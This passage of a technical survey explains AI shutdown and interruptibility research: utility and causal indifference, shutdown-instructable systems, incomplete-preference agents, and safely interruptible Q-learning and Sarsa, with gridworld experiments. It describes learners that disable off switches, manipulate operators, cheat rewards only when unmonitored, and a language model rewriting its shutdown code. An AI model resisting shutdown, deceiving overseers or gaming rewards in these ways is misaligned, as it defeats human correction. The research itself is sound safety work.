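The formula also rewards the robot for making sure that bad luck leads to a shutdown. Suppose the robot's utility is 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the robot only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and the correction makes a shutdown after tails worth 10 too. The robot therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A robot without access to the button could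 commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people shut it down.

Armstrong's wire avoids the problem with the arm, because his adjustment compares only outcomes that share the same history up to the random event. After tails and a press, the robot receives what it would have had if the signal had been blocked, which is 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 5, the same as watching. But the robot still acts as if the signal will be blocked. It would accept a bet that wins one box if the signal is blocked, which has a one-in-a-million chance, and loses a thousand boxes if it isn't.

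Soares and colleagues thought that counterfactual reasoning might solve the coin problem, but that the robot's neglect of switches and successors would be harder to fix. Until someone presses the switch, their robot behaves exactly like one that pursues only its normal task, so it puts no resources into preparing for shutdown. Telling it to preserve the switch above all else doesn't work either, since it might then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

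They also had no good definition of shutting down. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building, stopping all its machines at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building apart could require part of the agent to stay active for days. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later added that indifference treats the button press as a random event and ignores what the robot could learn from it about the operator's wishes.

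### Adding the operator to the definition

The 2015 model does not cover whether the operator presses the button at the right time. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) includes the operator and her values in its model, and defines control by how she and the robot interact. Its example is a chatbot rewarded for keeping people talking. The chatbot could influence whether a user asks it to stop, and it could open a new chat window after being told to stop.

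They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions. Obedience requires the system to shut down, along with any subagents, whenever the operator requests it. Vigilance requires the operator to request a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, stopping the system would be better than letting it continue. The system must not undermine this by deceiving her or withholding information. Caution requires that stopping the system would not leave people worse off than a neutral baseline. Without this condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

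Carey and Everitt prove that a system meeting all three conditions does people no harm on balance. Their obedience condition covers three of the four 2015 requirements: assisting with a shutdown, keeping the shutdown mechanism working and making subagents stop too. Their definition only partly rules out manipulation, which is the fourth. A system that cured cancer could meet the definition and still manipulate people into giving it more computing power, provided that they were better off overall.

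They then prove that utility indifference produces a weaker form of shutdown instructability, which doesn't cover requests that the robot's own behaviour has made impossible. Even this weaker result assumes that an indifferent robot leaves the operator vigilant, that it can still obey no matter what it did earlier, that both a request and its absence are always possible, and that stopping is never harmful. The first two assumptions remove most of the problem, since a robot that manipulates its operator violates the first and a robot with disobedient subagents violates the second.

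A variant called causal indifference, credited to Jessica Taylor (2016), gives the robot a reason to preserve its switch and build obedient subagents, which the 2015 formula did not. The robot adds its normal utility in a world where the button is set to "not pressed" to its shutdown utility in a world where it is set to "pressed", and ignores any influence it might have over which of these happens. Suppose that after a press, shutting down scores 0 and continuing to run scores −1,000. Maintaining the relay is worth 9.9 + 0 = 9.9 and letting it decay is worth 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the robot maintains it. Influencing the operator lowers the robot's score by 0.5 and gains it nothing, because the calculation fixes the press in advance. The robot gains nothing from the arm either, because setting the button by hand leaves the coin at even odds.

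But compensation doesn't stop the robot from manipulating its operator for other reasons. Carey and Everitt construct a case in which the operator wants a shutdown half the time. Manipulating her increases the robot's reward for its normal task, and sometimes also stops her from requesting a shutdown that she wants. Both kinds of indifferent robot manipulate her and then obey whatever she says, which leaves her with an expected utility of −1/4. They manipulate her for the extra reward, not to avoid a shutdown, and the missing request is a side effect.

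Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the robot's reward while requiring the robot to be obedient and cautious and to keep the operator vigilant. It meets their definition whenever any policy can. But they admit that vigilance and caution depend on what the operator truly values, and designers who could specify those values would have little need for a robot that takes correction. The algorithm is more useful as a target for other methods, such as training a system to explain the consequences of its plans, than as something to build.

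### Wanting a shutdown, or having no preference

The 2015 paper treated a robot that wants to be shut down as a failure. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) recommends building one deliberately. Such a robot will press its off button if it can reach it, and if it learns how to escape human control, it will shut down instead of harming people. This design meets the requirement that the robot not prevent a shutdown, but drops the requirement that it not cause one. The paper argues that the danger of the robot manipulating people into pressing the button is less serious than Soares and colleagues feared. A robot with access to the button doesn't need to manipulate anyone, but it also has to do some useful work before pressing it.

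Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts from the difficulty of getting the correction exactly right, which he calls a "knife edge". If a robot is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, any improvement to the long one makes the robot prefer it and perhaps resist shutdown. This holds only if the robot's preferences are complete, so Thornley proposes making them incomplete. In his example, someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Ordinary utility numbers cannot represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint.

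The robot he proposes has preferences among runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Under some further conditions, he proves that it maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different lengths. It behaves as if it could not affect when it will be shut down. In the worked example, blocking the button reduces the value of the task from 10 to 9.5 and gains nothing that the robot counts, so the robot leaves the button alone. Nobody has to calculate a correction, and the approach works whether the robot's goal is to deliver boxes or to make as many paperclips as possible.

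Engineers train such a robot by reducing its reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length, and by preventing it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. It can then earn the full reward only by choosing the length at random. One worry is that a robot with incomplete preferences could be led through a series of trades that leaves it worse off, and might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the robot can avoid this loss by making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers call keeping to such a plan irrational, but his proposal requires only that engineers can train a robot to do it.

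This design meets the requirements that the robot neither prevent nor cause a button press, but Thornley explicitly leaves out the requirements to accept modification, repair safety measures and pass the same behaviour on to new agents. The gap resembles the one in utility indifference. His robot won't give up anything to change the probability of a longer or shorter run, so it won't give up 0.1 to maintain the relay.

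Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the training method in 2026 on deep reinforcement learners in small grid worlds, where the robot collects coins and can press a button that delays the end of the run. Thorstad reports that the robots learned to choose short and long runs almost equally often while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in each. This is evidence that engineers can train the lack of preference in simple settings. But a perfectly neutral robot still chooses the longer run half the time when delaying the end loses it nothing, which means the experiment doesn't test obedience.

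Thorstad objects that the design can reduce how much the robot earns. If a short run offers 1 coin and a long one 1,000, an ordinary learner takes the long run, while a neutral one averages about 500 coins. The loss has no upper limit. It is hardly a defect when the robot could extend its run only by interfering with a shutdown, which the design is meant to discourage. It matters more when the operator would be glad to have the robot keep working.

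Thorstad also doubts that the design is necessary. Thornley had earlier proved that, under six assumptions, a robot with any preference between being shut down and continuing will reliably try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button. One assumption is that the robot cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to, and he argues that a robot that cares about respecting requests could behave in the same way. Thornley replies that an aversion to resisting shutdown is hard to train reliably, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, a robot that persuades a user to postpone a shutdown is resisting if it manipulates her, but not if it persuades her by doing good work.

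*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with a robot that has to learn what the operator wants. Each act has two parts, whether to shut down and what else to do, and preferences about one part must not depend on the other. The goal is a robot that can be turned off safely, neither blocks nor forces a shutdown, and otherwise works effectively. This goal again leaves out successors. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one good to outrank another whatever the amounts. A robot that ranked a working off switch above boxes would always maintain the relay, but it might also spend all day testing it, as Soares and colleagues warned of a robot that puts preserving its switch above everything else.

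## Learning as if no interruption will come again

Compensation changes the robot's reward for being stopped, whereas *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a peer-reviewed conference paper, leaves the reward alone and changes how the robot learns from a stop. Orseau and Armstrong looked for learners that would come to act as if they would never be interrupted again, however often people interrupted them.

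### Boxes in the rain

In the example from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a robot can either stay inside a warehouse and sort boxes or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so the robot earns 1 per box for it, compared with 0.6 per step for sorting and 0 for going outside. But it rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down quickly and carry it inside, which earns the robot nothing. The robot learns that outdoor work often fails, so it stays inside.

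These rewards don't quite produce the behavior described. If the robot is back inside after each delivery, as the description suggests, a trip takes two steps and yields 1, an average of 0.5 per step. Sorting yields 0.6, so the robot would do better to stay indoors even if it never rained. The example works if sorting yields 0.4 instead. Carrying then yields more than sorting in dry weather, but less once rain spoils half the trips and lowers the average for carrying to 0.25.

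The operator intervened only to keep the robot dry, but her interventions changed the task it was learning, so it stays indoors. The same bias had a more serious effect on Riedl's robot, which disabled its button.

*Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, an online post, shows that deleting every interrupted episode from the training data replaces one bias with another. In a version of its example set in the warehouse, the robot can take one of two routes. One earns 1/2 on average. The other crosses a wet ramp, where the robot earns 2/3 on half the trips and slips and earns nothing on the rest, so the average is 1/3. If the operator steps in at every slip and the engineers delete those trips, only the successful ramp trips remain in the data. The ramp then appears to be worth 2/3, so the robot prefers it, slips more often and needs more interruptions.

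### An interruption as a forced action

Orseau and Armstrong keep the interrupted episodes but describe them differently. In the rain story, the robot chooses to carry a box and the outcome is a shutdown. In their framework, the robot's control software replaces the chosen action with another. If the robot chooses to carry a box and the software makes it drive inside instead, the learning algorithm records driving inside as the action taken.

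The Q-value for carrying a box doesn't change, because the robot didn't carry one. The algorithm updates the Q-value for driving inside, and does so correctly, since driving in without a box earns nothing. It handles the interruption as if the robot had chosen to do something else for a while.

This works only if the software records the action the robot carried out. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the framework to anything that changes an action between the robot's choice and its execution, including safety constraints and damaged motors. They point out that Q-learning ignores such changes if the software records the action carried out, but takes them into account if it records the action the robot chose. The software in the warehouse robot whose Q-value for driving forward fell from 6.5 to 3.25 after a shutdown recorded the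 chosen action.

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- A function I(h) gives the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the history h of actions and observations so far calls for an interruption. For a simple button, El Mhamdi and colleagues set it to 1 when the button is pushed and to 0 when it is released. It could also respond automatically when the robot comes to the edge of a cliff.
- A number θ_t, also between 0 and 1, limits the probability of an interruption at step t.
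- An interruption policy π_INT determines what the robot does instead, such as stopping or backing away from the cliff.

The robot's own policy π is called the base policy. Combining it with the scheme gives the interruptible policy, which is what the robot actually follows:

INT_θ(π)(a | h) = θ_t · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ_t · I(h)) · π(a | h)

If the operator has pressed the button and θ_t is 0.9, the robot drives inside with probability 0.9 and carries on with its box with probability 0.1. The software draws again at every step, so the probability of holding the robot still for ten steps in a row is only about 0.35.

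θ_t is the probability that a press of the button takes effect, not the probability that the operator presses it. The designers build this probability into the robot, so a robot with a θ_t of 0.9 ignores one press in ten. This is an odd feature for an off switch, but the designers include it because of how the robot explores.

### What counts as safely interruptible

Suppose the robot has worked for t steps, with interruptions, and has produced the history h_t. Let V*(h_t) be the discounted reward that the best possible policy would expect from there if nobody ever interrupted the robot again, and V_π(h_t) the reward that the robot's base policy would expect under the same assumption. The base policy is safely interruptible if, for every function I and every interruption policy, there is a sequence θ_t that rises to 1 and for which

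V*(h_t) − V_π(h_t) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

In other words, if the operator stopped pressing the button after a long period of doing so, the robot would from then on do as well as one that had mastered the task without interruption. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average of this difference over time goes to 0. A robot can meet this version and still make mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

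Armstrong (2016), in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, calls this "safe policy change", and uses "corrigibility" for safe changes to an agent's values.

The comparison starts from the robot's current state, so a robot that has already broken its arm only has to do as well as a robot with a broken arm can. The definition also doesn't mention the switch, so a robot that piles boxes in front of the switch because that is the closest free floor space can still be safely interruptible. The definition does rule out a lasting habit of blocking the switch to avoid interruptions.

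### Why a robot that maximises its reward stays away

Orseau and Armstrong use a two-state world to show that the best policy under interruption can fail to meet this definition. The discount factor is 0.5. In state s1, action a earns 1 and leads to s2, while action b earns 0.9 and leaves the robot in s1. In s2, action a earns 1 and action b earns 0. An interruption can happen only in s2, where it forces the robot to take b.

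| State | Action | Reward now | Q-value if nobody interrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | a | 1 | 2 |
| s1 | b | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| s2 | a | 1 | 2 |
| s2 | b | 0 | 1 |

Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take a, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. If interruptions in s2 take effect at least half the time, a robot that starts in s1 and keeps choosing a still earns 1 at the first step. At the second step it earns at most 0.5 on average, which is discounted by half to 0.25. The remaining steps would add at most 0.5, even if nobody interrupted it again. The total is therefore at most 1.75, and the true value is lower because the interruptions continue.

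Taking b forever keeps the robot in s1 and is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8. A robot that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore never enters s2. The operator never interrupts it again, although nobody gave it a goal that involves her. If she retired, the robot would have no reason to change, so it would keep following a policy worth 1.8 when one worth 2 was available.

This robot has learned correctly. It has found the policy that earns the most under the actual conditions, which is what people usually want from reinforcement learning, and here that policy avoids the operator. A safely interruptible robot has to give up some reward. In this world it keeps walking into s2 and earns less than 1.75 when it could earn 1.8. The method thus removes the first premise of the argument for resistance, that the robot takes the actions it expects to earn the most reward.

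### The same interruption under Q-learning and Sarsa

Suppose the robot's table contains the Q-values above and the learning rate is 0.5. The robot is in s1, takes a, earns 1 and arrives in s2. There it would choose a again, but the operator presses the button and the software forces b.

Q-learning values s2 by its best action, a, so the new evidence is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and the Q-value of a in s1 stays at 2. Sarsa values s2 by the forced action, b, so the new evidence is 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and the Q-value of a in s1 falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. Since b in s1 has a Q-value of 1.9, the Sarsa robot prefers to stay where it is after a single interruption. Once nearly every press takes effect, Sarsa's Q-value for a in s1 settles at about 1.5 or less, while its Q-value for b settles at 1.8.

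Changing one term repairs Sarsa. When the robot updates its table, it draws the next action from its own base policy instead of using the forced one. In the example it would draw action a, except when exploring, and the entry would stay at 2. The robot still carries out action b. Orseau and Armstrong call this version Safe Sarsa and prove that it is safely interruptible under the same conditions as Q-learning.

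Langlois and Everitt found that whether a robot learns to ignore interruptions depends on whether the update uses the action it would have chosen or the one it was made to take. Orseau and Armstrong had explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by the first being off-policy and the second on-policy. But Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call virtual Sarsa, ignores interruptions just as Q-learning does, and they count it as on-policy because it still learns the value of the robot's current policy.

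Some methods have no such term to change. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variants of a policy and keep those that collect the most reward over a whole run, and interruptions lower that total. In the 2016 post, Armstrong thought it generally "not too hard" to find a suitable method for any particular agent, but his paper with Orseau left open whether methods that search directly among policies could easily be made safe.

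Langlois and Everitt's experiments support the caution. They trained four learners in a small grid world where the robot could disable its off switch. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy disabled it. In a second grid world, the robot could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves were random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and the other two avoided it.

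A learner that ignores forced actions also ignores those it causes itself, for example by damaging its motors. Designers can sometimes separate the two cases by recording the action the robot chose when damage changes what it does, and the action it executed when it is interrupted. This works only if they know in advance which forced actions will come from damage and which from interruptions.

### Why the switch must become reliable slowly

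The proof for Q-learning builds on older results about how the table converges. Suppose every entry is wrong by at most 1. Each update moves an entry towards the reward plus γ times the best entry for the next state. The reward is right on average and the best entry is wrong by at most 1, so on average this target is wrong by at most γ, which is less than 1. Repeated updates shrink the errors towards 0, and a falling learning rate averages out the effects of chance.

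The forced action does not appear in this calculation, so it affects which entry the robot updates next but not the value that the entry moves towards. The table therefore converges to the Q-values of the uninterrupted task, provided that the robot updates every entry infinitely often. If the robot also explores less and less, its base policy becomes the best policy for that task, as the definition requires. In ordinary Sarsa, the target does include the forced action, so the table converges to other values.

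The robot has to ignore some presses because of the condition that every entry be updated. Suppose the operator presses the button every time the robot enters s2, and every press takes effect. The robot then never tries a in s2, and that entry keeps its initial value, say 0. The table's value for s2 is what it would be if the robot could only take b there, so the entry for a in s1 is less than 1.5. A robot using Q-learning then avoids s2, just as one using Sarsa does. The theorem does not apply to Riedl's robot for a similar reason, since every press of its red button took effect from the first trial.

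A switch that works only some of the time is a poor safety device, so θ_t must also rise to 1. Orseau and Armstrong show how fast it can rise. On its nth visit to a state, the robot can explore with probability c/√n and ignore a press with probability c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. If both constants are 1 and the robot has four actions, the chance that it tries a particular action that is neither the forced one nor the one that looks best is 1/√n × 1/√n × 1/4 = 1/(4n). The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the robot tries that action infinitely often.

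If the chance of ignoring a press fell faster, as 1/n, the chance of trying the action would be 1/(4n^1.5). Over the robot's entire life, this adds up to about 0.65 expected tries, so the proof fails.

The permitted schedule is slow too. For a state in which the operator always presses the button, it gives these figures:

| Visits to the state | Chance that the next press is ignored | Presses ignored so far | Expected tries of the unpromising action so far |
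|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 19 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 199 | 2.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,999 | 3.6 |

Engineers could make the switch more reliable by choosing a small c′. At 0.001, the robot would obey at least 99.9% of presses from the first visit onwards, and the proof would still hold. But the robot would try the unpromising action a thousand times less often, an expected 0.0036 times in a million visits, so the guarantee would apply only after more visits than any warehouse robot will make.

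The trade-off is less severe where the operator presses the button only on some visits to a state, because the robot can explore on the other visits. Engineers could also avoid the trade-off by training the robot undisturbed and adding the switch afterwards. Orseau and Armstrong mention this option, but they were interested in robots that have to keep learning because their surroundings change. They leave open whether θ_t can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

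### An ideal learner that does not resist

Q-learning with a table is a limited method, and worries about off switches mostly concern far more capable systems. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also studied an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic world a computer program could describe. No real computer could run this agent, but studying it can show whether intelligence itself leads an agent to resist interruption.

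The best-known ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, considers every computable world, weights each by its plausibility, and plans using those weights. AIXI was unsuitable because its behaviour depends on its initial weights, and it may never explore enough to find the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong instead adapted a design that Hutter and Tor Lattimore published in 2011. This agent has a numbered list of all deterministic computable worlds. It assumes that it is in the first one that fits everything it has observed, and follows the best policy for that world. It occasionally acts at random for log t steps, in case its assumption is wrong.

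In the original design, these random stretches begin so rarely that θ_t can rise no faster than 1 − 1/log(log t). After a million steps, the agent would still ignore 38% of presses. Orseau and Armstrong made the stretches more frequent, which lets θ_t rise as 1 − 1/log(t + 1), so the agent would ignore only about 7% of presses at the same point.

The proof works by elimination. Whenever a prediction fails, the agent moves further down the list, but it never moves past the true world, so it eventually stops. Suppose it has stopped at a false world whose best policy is noticeably worse than the truly best one. Then some course of action, of limited length, would expose a false prediction. Because the random stretches keep getting longer and some of them escape interruption, the agent will sooner or later follow that course by chance and have to move on, which contradicts the assumption. The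 random stretches also take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so its average loss goes to 0. This establishes safe interruptibility in the weaker sense, and only for worlds without chance events.

Yudkowsky (2017) argues in *Interruptibility* that results of this kind don't cover the case people worry about. He writes that the method changes only what happens after an actual interruption, so it doesn't help with a system that foresees an interruption before it has ever been shut off. He adds that a sufficiently advanced system that knew about the interruptibility code would have no reason to keep it.

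Yudkowsky's first objection is too strong, because the ideal agent does plan ahead and still doesn't avoid interruptions. Every world on its list treats the agent's actions as inputs. An interruption overrides those actions, so the agent doesn't predict it and always plans as if it will carry out its own plan. A robot that also predicts what its own control software will do can foresee interruptions, so the objection applies to it in full. The language model that controlled Palisade's robot dog could read and rewrite the code that was meant to shut it down.

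His other objection applies even to the ideal agent, which has no more reason to maintain its switch than the compensated robot had to maintain its relay.

Such an agent also won't prepare for a scheduled interruption. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that its operator stops for an hour every night at 2 a.m. The operator would want the robot to finish or secure its work beforehand, but a robot that acts as if no interruption will come may start lifting a heavy box at 1:59. They think scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

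### What must be true of the robot and its world

For Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, the guarantee depends on several conditions besides the schedule:

- The reward function is correct.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the robot can get from any of them to any other.
- The robot's state representation includes everything that affects what will happen next.
- The robot goes on trying every action in every state, without end.
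- People interrupt the robot only through the channel that the designers built for the purpose.

The condition about rewards matters because a safely interruptible robot doesn't learn from being stopped whether it was doing something wrong. If the operator stops it from driving over a cable, and the reward function doesn't penalize driving over cables, it will head for the cable again. Langlois and Everitt built a small example in which the robot could do a task as intended for 2 points or exploit a flaw in the rewards for 3. A supervisor first ran the robot's policy in a simulation, and if it cheated there, she aborted the real task at a loss of 3 points. Robots trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to cheat and getting caught. Those trained with the evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in the real task. Langlois and Everitt prefer the robots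 that get caught, because their failures at least show the designers that the rewards are wrong.

The second condition excludes permanent shutdowns, after which the robot can neither work nor learn, so the theorem covers only pauses and takeovers. The condition also excludes irreversible accidents, which is hard to reconcile with the demand for endless exploration. Suppose the operator presses the button because the robot is about to drive off a loading dock. The proof requires the robot to ignore such presses occasionally and try driving off, and to be able to get back onto the dock afterwards.

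The requirement on the state representation is equally strict. If it does not distinguish a wet floor from a dry one, the robot's Q-values average over both, and the weight of each in the average may depend on when the operator intervenes.

Orseau and Armstrong intended interruptions to come through a specific signal, perhaps one with a digital signature, rather than from anyone at any time. If a passer-by blocks the robot's path or cuts its power at the wall, the control software has not replaced any action, so the robot learns from the event as it learned from the rain and may come to avoid passers-by.

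### Behaviour before convergence

Even when all these conditions hold, Orseau and Armstrong prove only that the effect of interruptions on the robot's choices disappears in the limit of infinite experience. They set no bound on how long the effect can remain large. A robot could avoid the operator for its first million steps, or disable its switch while exploring, and still be safely interruptible by their definition.

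Q-learning can easily go through such a phase. Suppose the values in its table start at 0 in the two-state world, and the operator interrupts the robot on its first ten visits to s2. The robot has then seen only the results of b there, so s2 looks poor and it prefers to stay in s1. It will correct this only after it has returned to s2 and tried a without being interrupted, perhaps several times. The correction takes longer if the robot explores less often or its switch is more reliable.

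Richard Möhn noticed that the theorem guarantees only convergence, and tried to find out what happens in practice. Möhn trained Q-learning and a variant of Sarsa to balance a pole on a moving cart, and interrupted them whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right of the centre. Both learners then kept the cart further to the left. Its average position shifted from −0.06 to −0.12 with Sarsa, and from −0.07 to −0.16 with Q-learning.

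The experiment didn't test the theorem, so its results don't show that Q-learning is no safer than Sarsa. An interruption ended the episode with a reward of 0, and no other policy took over the cart. To the learner, crossing the line was an event in its environment that stopped further reward, and both methods learn to avoid such events. Möhn drew no firm conclusion, because he could not explain several patterns in the data and suspected that some came from errors in his code. He listed a version with a forced policy and a rising θ_t among the experiments still to be done.

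## When the conditions for safe interruptibility fail

Like Möhn's cart, Riedl's robot used Q-learning and came to avoid interruptions. It went out of its way to disable its button, even though Orseau and Armstrong had proved Q-learning safely interruptible. The experiment does not contradict the proof, because a button press in Riedl's grid world is not an interruption in the theorem's sense.

### Why Riedl's Q-learner disables its button

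Q-learning moves each entry of its table towards r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b), where r and s′ are the reward and the state that followed the recorded action. The max keeps a poor action that the operator forces in s′ from affecting the entry, but changes in r or s′ still affect it.

Suppose the robot is on the goal cell, the discount factor is 0.99, and nobody has pressed the button yet. Working there has a Q-value of 1,000, and the best action in a neighbouring cell has a Q-value of 989. The operator presses the button just as the robot chooses to work, and remote control drives it one cell away. Riedl and Harrison call a press "a stochastic state change", meaning a random event in the world. If the software records it that way, the robot chose to work, lost 1 point and ended up next to the goal. This step gives a new estimate for working of −1 + 0.99 × 989 = 978, compared with 10 + 0.99 × 1,000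 = 1,000 for an undisturbed step. With a learning rate of 0.5, the Q-value of working falls to 989.

In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, the software would record that the robot drove away from the goal. The 978 would then count towards the entry for driving away, where it is correct, and the entry for working would stay at 1,000. The theorem still would not have covered Riedl's robot, because every press took effect.

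The losses add up in Riedl's world because each press lasts several steps. The robot's state includes the operator's position, so low values spread back to situations where she is approaching a working button. They don't spread to situations where the button is disabled, so the robot learns a higher value for the detour.

In Langlois and Everitt's terms, Riedl's button presses are part of the transition function, which describes what follows from an action, and the robot adapts to them as it would to a slippery floor. But no transition function can reproduce the decisions of a supervisor who inspects the robot's entire policy before deciding whether to step in.

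The 2016 method uses the ordinary Q-learning update rule, and its theorem only restricts what the software records and how often presses take effect. Riedl and Harrison instead describe it as a modified Q-learning in which rewards received after an interruption don't update earlier Q-values. They also object that engineers have to find the schedule for θ_t by experiment. Orseau and Armstrong gave a formula for the schedule but left open its constants, which determine how long the robot takes to learn.

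### The off-switch grid world

The proof covers robots that store their Q-values in a table. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested its prediction on two learners that used neural networks instead. In their off-switch world, a robot has to reach a goal across a warehouse by going through a narrow corridor, where it might collide with workers. Each time it enters a particular cell in the corridor, there is a 50% chance that it is interrupted and has to stay there until the run ends. Stepping on a button elsewhere in the warehouse disables the interruption but makes the route longer. The robot earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every step, and a run lasts at most 100 steps.

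Suppose the direct route takes eight steps and going to the button adds four. On the direct route, the robot scores 42 if nothing stops it and −100 if something does, an average of −29. If it goes to the button first, it scores 38 every time. Disabling the switch therefore earns the robot 67 more points on average.

Leike and colleagues judged the robots by a separate performance measure that the robots never observed. It equals the reward on uninterrupted runs, so in this example it is 42 for the direct route and 38 for the detour. They admit that the measure only approximates the 2016 definition and can fail if a robot knows in advance whether something will interrupt it.

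One of the learners, A2C, is a policy-gradient method with an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes the actor more likely to choose it again. A2C is on-policy. The other learner, Rainbow, is off-policy and builds on the system that learned to play Atari games. Leike and colleagues trained each learner 20 times for a million steps and dropped the worst quarter of the runs, mainly because A2C was unstable.

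A2C learned to press the button, but Rainbow did not. This is what the theory suggests, although the proof covers neither algorithm. Rainbow didn't need a switch whose reliability increases gradually, because half of its visits to the interruption cell were uninterrupted, and it could learn the value of continuing from those.

Rainbow's result depended on two changes that Leike and colleagues made to the software. They had Rainbow update the action that held it in place (up) instead of the one it had chosen (left). They also switched off multi-step returns, a standard feature that adds up the rewards from several actual steps before using an estimate for the rest. In the two-state world described earlier, suppose the robot takes action a in s1 and the operator forces b in s2. A two-step return values a at 1 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, which is the same as ordinary Sarsa and less than the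 correct 2. An engineer who installed standard Rainbow might therefore get a robot that avoids its operator.

Langlois and Everitt later compared four learners in this off-switch world. Virtual Sarsa learned to leave the switch alone, but late in training it became more likely to disable it again, and individual runs alternated between the two strategies. They think their fixed learning rate was probably the cause. The convergence proofs require the learning rate to shrink, so a robot trained with a fixed rate may not settle on the right behaviour, even after 100 million steps.

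### Several robots learning side by side

The 2016 theorem also assumes that the robot learns alone. El Mhamdi and colleagues imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars earn reward for reaching their destination quickly and lose some for being too close to the vehicle in front. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, whereas Bob, in the car behind, never intervenes. Adam is afraid to brake when Bob's car is right behind him, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, because the reward from fewer delays outweighs the small penalty. Adam then doesn't dare to brake when he wants to slow down on a snowy road, even though his brakes still work.

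Nobody interrupted Bob's car, but it still learned from how Adam's interruptions affected traffic, because Adam's car is part of its environment, just as the remote control was part of the environment of Riedl's robot. A malicious Adam could choose his interruptions so that Bob's car learns to drive dangerously.

The 2016 definition compares a robot with the best possible policy. With several learners, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, and their policies may never settle. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore define safety by what the robots learn from each step. A group is dynamically safely interruptible if it meets two conditions for every pattern of interruptions:

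1. There is a sequence θ_t that rises to 1 while the robots still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the current Q-values, the state and the recorded action, the probability of each possible result of an update does not depend on θ_t.

Interruptions may therefore affect which entries the robots update, but not what they learn from any one update. This guarantees less about the robots' eventual behaviour. If they could settle into several stable patterns, interruptions might push them towards a worse one.

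Robots meet the definition fairly easily if each one observes what all the others do and keeps a Q-value for every combination of actions. Q-learning then works as before, as long as the robots explore enough. But with five robots and four actions each, every robot's table needs 1,024 entries per state. Engineers often use independent learners instead, which keep Q-values only for their own actions and so need four entries per state.

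Independent learners can't tell an interruption of another robot from chance. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove this with a game in which two robots earn 1 point if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. In a warehouse version, two robots carry a long beam and have to choose the same aisle. Suppose robot B prefers the left aisle but explores by choosing at random on one step in five. If nobody interrupts it, B goes left 90% of the time, so robot A learns that going left is worth 0.9. If B's operator tries to send it right every time and 90% of her interruptions take effect, B goes left only 9% of the time. Robot A then learns that going left is worth 0.09 and going right 0.91, so it changes aisles because B was interrupted.

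The remedy is to discard interrupted experience. After each step, every robot receives a signal indicating whether any of them was under an operator's control, and if so, none of them learns from that step. On the remaining steps, B goes left 90% of the time, and A's estimate returns to 0.9. Likewise, Bob's car would learn only from steps on which Adam's car was driving itself, so following too closely would bring it only the penalty.

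Discarding data can also introduce a bias, as in the wet ramp example, where the operator stepped in only after the robot slipped. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this bias by assuming that an interruption replaces an action before anyone knows its result. Under this assumption, knowing whether an interruption occurred does not help predict the outcome if the state and everyone's actions are already known. An operator who waits for the result before interrupting violates this assumption.

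The remedy also uses a lot of data. If the operators of three robots press their buttons at every step and 90% of the presses take effect, only one step in a thousand is free of interruptions. Trying a new combination of actions is rarer, because all three robots may have to explore and ignore a press at the same moment. If each robot explores one time in ten and ignores one press in ten, this happens once in a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect real operators to interrupt less often, which would allow faster schedules. They leave neural networks to future work and warn that a network may overfit to the situations that interruptions push the robots into.

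### A robot that misreads its surroundings

*Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) drops two more assumptions: that the robot perceives its state correctly and that the operator can interrupt it in any state. It adds an adversary, which can be an attacker, a software bug or a faulty sensor. In the paper's example, an attacker feeds a self-driving car false traffic reports. Because the car always takes the route that looks best, the attacker can steer it onto a forest road and ambush it.

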